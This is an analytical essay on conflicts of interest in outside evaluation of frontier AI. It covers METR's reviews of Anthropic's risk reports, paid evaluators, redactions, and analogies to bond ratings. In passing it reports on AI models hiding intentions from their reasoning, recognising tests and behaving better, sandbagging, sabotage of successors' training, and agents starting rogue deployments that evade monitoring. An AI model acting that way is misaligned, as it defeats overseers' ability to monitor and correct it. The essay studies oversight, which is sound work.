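Pressure could also affect the rules employees use to judge a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may significantly help such people but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic disclosed both facts,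 so a careful reader can object, and there may be good technical reasons for the change. But under the old wording, the same evidence might have led to a different verdict.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no equity in Anthropic, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reports that the Trust has not done so. However, Anthropic has invited METR to review three of its risk assessments.

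### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

These reviews come closest to a controlled comparison between evaluators who work for a developer and evaluators who don't. METR, which takes no fee from Anthropic, used the published evidence and some confidential material to assess arguments that Anthropic's staff had already made. If owning shares had badly distorted the staff's conclusions, we might expect METR to have reached different ones.

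| Published | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |

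Sabotage here means actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed with Anthropic's report mainly over whether Opus 4 would reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR thought training could have taught the model to leave them out.

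METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Such pressure can make a model harder to monitor by teaching it to write acceptable reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many of the criticisms, and the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

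METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview only one, whose account broadly matched the company's. METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

By early 2026 it had become harder to show what a model could not do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised two major objections. Opus 4.6 might recognize artificial tests and behave better in them, and Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report again, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones in an updated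 review.

Most of the 16 employees presumably owned Anthropic shares, and their answers could affect whether the company would have to take stronger precautions. They had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three initially thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It wrote that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher in that time.

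METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest probability anyone could choose in this survey was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If sixteen researchers had each put the chance at 40%, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. The questionnaire also stated that the survey would help decide whether the model had reached the next danger level, and it introduced the key question by referring to abilities "we don't expect to see".

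Another problem with the follow-up was that Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more danger. Suppose three in ten respondents on each side had misread the question. Checking only the five worried answers would leave 3.5 worried respondents on average. Checking all 16 answers would leave 6.8, because about three of the reassuring answers would also change. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

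One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In the first version of its May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting this as a "no". METR dropped the criticism from the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

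A weak argument doesn't make its authors dishonest. Anthropic's researchers worked with Opus 4.6 every day and may have been rightly confident that it couldn't replace a junior colleague, even though they supported that belief with a poor survey. Anthropic had also disclosed the five original answers in the model's system card and told METR about the missing one. The statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate and should not have appeared, but people trying to deceive would probably not have given METR the information that exposed the error.

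Most of the flaws in the survey made the model look less capable, as one would expect if the survey's designers hoped to rule out the danger. This is consistent with sincere bias, though METR was looking for this kind of flaw. At least one mistake made the model look more capable. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert sabotage had problems, and that Opus 4.6 was therefore probably worse at it than the company had reported.

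METR's agreement doesn't prove that Anthropic was honest either. Anthropic supplied the confidential evidence and could veto publication of the two 2026 reviews, although it didn't use that right to change METR's conclusions. METR had also read Anthropic's argument before forming its own view. All three conclusions were that the risk was low, which was probably true each time. Equity would matter more for a model that was close to being too dangerous to release, and METR has not yet reviewed a risk report on a model that both sides agreed was that close.

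## Outside evaluators hired by the developer

METR didn't charge Anthropic, so it could tell the company that an argument was inadequate without putting a fee at risk. Company auditors, credit-rating agencies and many safety inspectors are paid by the businesses they assess. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, after the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Some evaluators of frontier AI are now paid this way too.

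Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the developer pays for the evaluation of its own model. It chooses the evaluator after reading what the candidates have published about other models, and the two agree on a fee. The developer also decides which version of the model the evaluator tests, for which dangers, for how long and with how much computing power. When the work ends, it decides whether to hire the same evaluator again.

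The fee may do the least harm, even though it attracts the most suspicion, because an evaluator with a signed contract can get the same amount whatever she finds. The prospect of renewal can still bias her. The choice of evaluator matters more than the fee, since a developer that hires only people with lenient methods will get lenient reports without asking anyone to lie. The scope of the contract also matters, because an evaluator is unlikely to report on a danger it leaves out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that OpenAI's embedded evaluators had "very narrow scopes to their access".

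### When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

The usual defence of having developers pay their evaluators is that an evaluator's business depends on its credibility, so covering up a danger would put the whole business at risk. Whether that risk deters an evaluator depends on how much the next contract is worth.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious danger in a new model and could describe it as a minor issue. Her firm hopes for another contract with the developer, worth $40 million to the firm. It has a 90% chance of getting the contract after a favourable report and a 50% chance after an adverse one, so an adverse report costs it 0.4 × $40 million, or $16 million on average. If the firm understates the danger and is later exposed, it will lose $100 million in lawsuits and lost clients. Understating the danger is therefore profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 16%.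 At 5% the firm gains an average of $11 million, and at 25% it loses an average of $9 million.

In general, let d be the amount by which an adverse report lowers the chance of renewal, V the value of the next contract, e the chance of exposure and L the loss that follows. Reputation keeps an evaluator who cares only about money honest if

eL > dV.

Exposure takes three steps. First, the danger has to cause visible harm, or someone else has to find it. Investigators then have to trace the harm to that model, and finally show that the evaluator knew. If the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, are 30%, 50% and 50%, the chance of exposure is 7.5%.

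| Evaluator's situation | Average cost of an adverse report | Cost of an exposed whitewash | Leniency pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopes for one more contract | $16 million | $100 million | 16% |
| Also has $400 million of other business with the developer, and an adverse report adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing it | $36 million | $100 million | 36% |
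| Hopes for one more contract, but a scandal would also drive away other clients worth $300 million | $16 million | $400 million | 4% |
| Will get the next contract whatever it reports | $0 | $100 million | Never pays |

These figures are invented, and most evaluators also have a conscience, which makes leniency less attractive than it looks in the table. But the calculation only covers deliberate leniency. The forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them didn't notice they were doing it. An evaluator like them would never consider the chance of exposure, and might not have told a lie that anyone could expose.

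### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture in September 2026, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's staff will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as Anthropic intends, and test their safeguards. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to release them, and talk directly to employees. It expects Accenture to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI.

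Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. These figures don't show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

Accenture is also a major customer. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is now Anthropic's largest Claude Code user, according to Stanciuc. TechInformed reported that the joint group includes engineers who build Claude into the systems of Accenture's clients.

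Accenture has good reason to want to know Claude's faults, because its programmers use the model every day. But it also earns money by installing Claude for other companies, and a public warning about the model could lose it some of that work. Accenture could serve both interests by giving Anthropic frank advice in private and publishing mild reports, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

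Accenture also has some protection that smaller evaluators lack. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it could replace some lost Claude business with work on OpenAI's models. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would amount to about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is roughly $70 billion a year, but a scandal could frighten clients who have nothing to do with AI. It is hard to tell from outside whether that risk outweighs the extra business Accenture does with Anthropic.

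On the day that Anthropic announced the partnership, AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, whose signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. Under Anthropic's own conditions for independence, published a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic names Accenture in the update as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't depend financially on Anthropic, but it could still very much want to keep Anthropic as a client.

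Stanciuc reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet. Until it does, Anthropic can decide whether to give Accenture more work.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI had published its own terms for outside testing ten months earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company wrote that it offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It also wrote that no payment depends on the results.

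OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check facts. Contract excerpts released by the company allow assessors to publish for academic purposes if the publication is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential without permission and has OpenAI's written approval. One excerpt classes the assessor's own work and the contract's terms as confidential. Another lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research based on publicly available models.

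The ban on payment for results is worth having, but it wouldn't affect the $16 million in the example, which comes from the next contract. Confidentiality could make the incentive to be lenient harder to resist. Someone could expose a whitewash only by comparing the published report with what the evaluator found, and the contract may keep her findings secret. If secrecy cut the chance of exposure from 20% to 10%, leniency would gain the firm $6 million on average instead of losing it $4 million. OpenAI still has a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since details of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals.

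Outside assessors have influenced OpenAI's work under these terms. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions of the model to be more dangerous, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because few organizations have the necessary infrastructure. OpenAI changed its method in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

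OpenAI has since published more about testing, but hasn't addressed the problem of renewal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers test methods and doesn't mention pay. In it, OpenAI asks people who test the abilities of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own programming agent. This request is more likely to reveal dangerous abilities than to hide them, even if it might look like interference, because a model can often do more with good software around it. OpenAI may also be happy for its models to look capable, because that helps sell them.

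OpenAI chose four organizations for its embedded programme in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods, neither of which appeared in the 2025 terms. The rules on publication have also improved for at least one assessor. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Apollo that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

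Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different kind of stake. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is reassuring about Goodfire's motives, but a sale at that price would be worth far more than any testing contract, and a ban on payment for results wouldn't cover an evaluator that hoped for a takeover offer.

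### Apollo's case for charging

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It generally asks the organizations it works for to pay the market rate, at least until the field is mature enough for other arrangements.

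Apollo has four rules on conflicts of interest:

- It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- It takes no other grants or investments from organizations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It excludes any employee with a financial interest in an organization from evaluating that organization.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The second rule stops a developer from rewarding a mild report with a generous donation, and goes further than OpenAI's ban on payment for results. The third covers shares like those that Anthropic's own evaluators hold. But the rules let Apollo accept repeat business from a developer, as almost any paying arrangement would. If Apollo earned much of its income from one developer, the rules alone wouldn't stop it worrying about the next contract.

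In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. Apollo considers this the best way to reduce extreme risks from AI. Such a company can raise money from investors, which could make it less dependent on any single client, but the investors would probably want it to win more contracts.

Six Apollo staff are spending four months working inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to see which questions Apollo couldn't answer.

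### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Standard and Poor's, one of the two main American rating agencies, charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made the same change, which gave researchers an unusually good chance to test whether it matters who pays.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard and Poor's charged investors, Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard and Poor's started to charge issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

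Standard and Poor's became more generous only towards bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay more in fees or because the bond was of lower quality. A change in the agency's general standards would have been more likely to affect all its ratings.

The comparison suggests that a reputation built over decades wasn't enough to make an agency's ratings independent of who paid. It doesn't show which ratings were more accurate. Standard and Poor's may have been too harsh when investors paid, in which case the change would have corrected that bias or replaced it with another.

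Competition between rating agencies can make the issuer-pays model worse. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that learn something about an investment's quality and then offer the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only for the ratings it decides to publish. Some investors allow for possible bias, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating earns the fee but risks its reputation if the investment fails.

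When there is only one rating agency, an issuer that dislikes its rating can only go without, but when there are two, it can show investors the better rating and keep quiet about the worse one. Economists call this ratings shopping, and it has the same effect as running several tests and reporting only the most favourable. Bolton and colleagues found that competition can therefore leave investors worse informed than a monopoly would. Ratings inflation is also more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer. This is worrying for AI, because the temptation to go easy on new models would be greatest when sales were growing fast and nothing had yet gone badly wrong.

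They suggested making issuers pay before they see the rating and making agencies disclose every rating they produce. OpenAI's ban on payment for results works much like the first measure. The second is missing when a developer can withhold approval for publication. A developer with three outside reports on a model could quote the mildest at launch, and customers might never learn about the other two. The signatories of the AI evaluators' letter want developers to invite several organizations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ, which would make it much harder for a developer to present only the most favorable report.

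### Garages that compete for drivers

Vehicle emissions tests are a clearer case of harm to outsiders. The driver pays a garage to test the car and wants it to pass, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Price restrictions kept garages from competing freely on price, but they could compete illegally by being lenient. Garages with more competitors passed more of their customers' vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

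The second result is close to a measurement of d in the formula above, the drop in the chance of repeat business after an adverse report. When a garage had more competitors, an unhappy driver had more places to go, so the garage stood to lose more business by being honest. Bennett and colleagues also found evidence that new garages used leniency to break into the market. They inferred leniency from patterns in pass rates across 28 million tests rather than observing it directly, but they had far more data than anyone has on AI evaluators.

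A developer that voluntarily hires an evaluator may want to know whether its model is dangerous. That could change when Illinois starts to require annual audits in 2028. Developers will then need an auditor whether or not they expect to learn anything, and some may look for the one who causes the least trouble. They would be like drivers who need an emissions certificate but have little use for an accurate test. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law requires auditors to be independent and qualified. Its effect will depend largely on how strictly Illinois defines those words.

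### A market with a handful of clients

Rating agencies have thousands of clients, while an evaluator of frontier AI can have only a few. Having fewer clients can make leniency more profitable, because a scandal puts less business at risk. Suppose that each client is worth $40 million, that a scandal would drive all of them away, and that an adverse report still costs the evaluator $16 million on average. With 1,000 clients, a scandal costs $40 billion, so leniency pays only if the chance of exposure is below 0.04%. With four clients, a scandal costs $160 million, so leniency pays whenever the chance is below 10%.

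Standard and Poor's raised its ratings when issuers began to pay, even though by this calculation rating agencies should have had almost no reason to be lenient. The calculation probably exaggerates how much a scandal hurts an agency. Both big agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, and both still dominate the market. If reputation didn't fully protect bond ratings from leniency, it will probably protect AI evaluations less, because the evaluators have fewer clients and the disasters they are supposed to foresee are much rarer than defaults.

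Developers could narrow the market further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes talks about barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. METR has since agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule must allow an organization to serve more than one developer. If a rule did bind whole organizations, each could have only one embedded client at a time and would lose much of the protection of having several.

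The shortage of qualified evaluators weakens the incentive to be lenient. A driver can find another garage in minutes, but a developer that drops a respected evaluator may struggle to replace it, and journalists will ask why the evaluator left. In the example, an adverse report cuts the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. If the evaluator is hard to replace, the cut might be only 10 points. An adverse report would then cost the evaluator an expected $4 million, and leniency would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 4%.

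A few well-known evaluators may therefore be in a stronger position than garages. Their position could weaken as the field grows. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend $2 billion on expanding it, and newcomers will need clients. If the newcomers behave like the new garages in New York, they will put pressure on every evaluator to be lenient. But more evaluators could also check one another's claims about publicly available models, which would make misleading claims more likely to be exposed.

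### What the money buys

Defenders of paid evaluation argue that nobody else will pay for enough of it. METR's recent commitments of about $71 million are large for a nonprofit, but Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest about 28 times as much over five years. OpenAI similarly says it offers payment because the field needs stable funding.

Money affects what an evaluator can find. OpenAI notes in its playbook that AISI improved models' performance in its simulated cyberattacks by up to 59% when it raised their budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. Even an honest evaluator would have underestimated the danger if it could afford only the smaller budget.

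A somewhat biased evaluator with plenty of money can be more useful than an unbiased one without it. Suppose the unbiased evaluator detects a dangerous model half the time and always reports it, while the better-funded one detects it 90% of the time but reports it in only 70% of those cases. The public gets a warning 63% of the time from the better-funded evaluator and 50% of the time from the unbiased one. The developer may hear about the danger 90% of the time and be able to fix it. If the better-funded evaluator reported fewer than about 56% of the dangers it found, the public would get more warnings from the unbiased one.

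This argument holds for staff and computing power but not for access, which developers can evidently give to evaluators they don't pay. Anthropic gives METR access, and METR charges no fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which neither the nonprofit nor its staff accept payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

Paid evaluators can also report results that are awkward for their clients. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it knew that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of these samples that it recognized a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. An evaluator that only wanted to please its client could have left that out. OpenAI cited the finding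 as a reason to interpret the favorable result cautiously.

One case can't show how paid evaluators behave in general, and this finding qualified a reassuring result without overturning it. Nobody has yet compared paid and unpaid evaluators of the same frontier model closely enough to say whether the fee changes what they report. Developers could make that comparison possible by giving both groups the same access, computing budget and right to publish.

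## Outside evaluators who take no fee but need access

Access is also a reward, and a developer can withdraw it from an evaluator who takes no fee. A contractor who loses a client can look for another, but an evaluator who loses access to an unreleased model can't get it elsewhere, because only its developer has it.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR took no payment for any of them, but it worked with the developer on 12. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run. METR could test an American company's model after release, as any customer can, but it produced every listed report on an American model with the company's involvement.

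### What METR accepts and refuses

METR runs on donations and a small contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AISI. It has never accepted money from an AI company. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including any they direct through someone else. Refusing employees' donations probably costs METR a lot of money, because Anthropic's employees have pledged large amounts of stock to charity and many of them care about AI safety.

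METR does accept free tokens from developers, and describes the amount as significant. It uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that stopped supplying them would raise METR's costs. METR could spend part of its $71 million in donations on tokens for public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. One remaining conflict is social. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. The forensic psychologists in the earlier experiment shifted their scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer they had never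 met, so an evaluator who has known a developer's researchers for years could easily be more generous to them without noticing.

### When softening a report seems to serve the public

A paid evaluator who softens a report protects its income. An unpaid evaluator may have a better motive for softening one, because keeping the developer's goodwill could preserve the access it needs to catch a worse problem next year.

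Suppose an evaluator cares only about informing the public, and measures the value of each disclosure in points. If the developer invites her back, she expects to reveal things worth A = 100 points. Publishing a particular claim now is worth b points, but lowers her chance of an invitation by d. She does best to publish only if

b > dA.

| Claim | Value of publishing it | Drop in her chance of an invitation | Expected cost | Her best choice |
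|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor criticism | 2 points | 5 percentage points | 5 points | Leave it out |
| Minor criticism of a tolerant developer | 2 points | 1 percentage point | 1 point | Publish |
| Serious danger | 50 points | 30 percentage points | 30 points | Publish |
| Serious danger at a vindictive developer | 50 points | 60 percentage points | 60 points | Leave it out |

A more conscientious evaluator still has this problem, because the more she cares about future dangers, the more she values the access she needs to find them. She resembles the truth-seeking scientist in Bright's model, who misreports a result for the good of the field. Each small omission looks harmless, but 20 omitted criticisms worth two points each add up to 40 points, nearly as many as the serious danger is worth.

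The invented figures don't show how large d is in practice. It may be small at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and three months later METR staff began eleven weeks of work inside the company.

### What METR left out of the Frontier Risk Report

METR has described how its need for access affected one of its own reports, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start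 small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

The finding was unwelcome to all four companies, but none of them had the right to block it. This was an improvement, because METR had needed companies' approval for some earlier reports. But METR let any company leave silently until that company had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether another developer started and then dropped out.

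Silent exits can make the remaining developers look better than the industry as a whole. If one developer in five has a serious weakness in its controls, and half of those developers leave when METR finds it, only one in nine of those that stay has the weakness. Since four of the largest developers stayed, the effect on this report was probably modest.

The companies could also redact non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it acknowledged was subjective. The companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts.

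METR wrote that it showed restraint because its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". For this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it dropped a criticism of a company that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

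METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and it may well be right. An evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't defend, and leaving out irrelevant ones wouldn't change a reader's conclusion. But METR decided what was defensible and relevant while hoping the companies would take part again later in the year. If it held flattering claims to a lower standard, the report would be biased towards the companies even though every sentence was sound.

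The lack of comparisons also weakens the commercial incentive for safety. If one company's monitoring was much worse than the others', customers couldn't learn which company it was and switch to a competitor. They also can't favor the safest developer if evaluators avoid identifying it.

METR volunteered these details, though an evaluator that only wanted to please the companies would have had little reason to. METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

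### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Evaluators spent little time working inside developers before September 2026. GovAI describes two early visits. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

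Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised much more in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not its competitors followed.

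Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, but nobody outside the company could enforce it. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments OpenAI arranged in November but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

The promises also left open who would control publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another source pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

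Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

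Anthropic's distinction gives established evaluators more freedom than newcomers. This may be sensible, since a newcomer is more likely to misunderstand an experiment or reveal a secret by accident. But it means a new evaluator has to use its first reports to earn the trust of the company it is assessing.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team got company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risk, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned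 conclusions about it.

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied a lot that autumn. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) had agreed to let Anthropic edit the summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under different terms on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had started before the October announcement.

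| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release | The model through an external interface, and some company information | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
| October review of a risk report's section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing |
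| November assessment of how much AI speeds up research | Extensive internal data, and interviews with staff | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so |

### The November assessment and its redactions

METR published the third of these on November 5, after trying to measure how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up the company's research. This matters because AI that improves AI could bring dangerous abilities sooner than anyone has prepared for. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, so the work began before Amodei's essay. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took free tokens for the work but no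 payment.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR states at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

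The published evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's method. A reader with only these numbers could reasonably settle on 1.5, and would have to take METR's word that the redacted evidence supports a higher figure. METR also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

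Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would help competitors, and faster competitors could make the race more dangerous. But the same reason applies to almost any evidence on this question, so a developer with something to hide could use it to justify the same cuts as an honest one.

METR handled these redactions better than those in the Frontier Risk Report. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and said that its descriptions covered every redaction important to its conclusions, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

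Access let METR catch something that no outsider could have seen. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

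Anthropic's public statement was true by its own estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two. METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline estimate, which served Anthropic's interests in one way. Investors about to buy shares may well like to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed, even if the news frightens other people. They are less likely to welcome an outsider's finding that the company's public account of a danger was incomplete.

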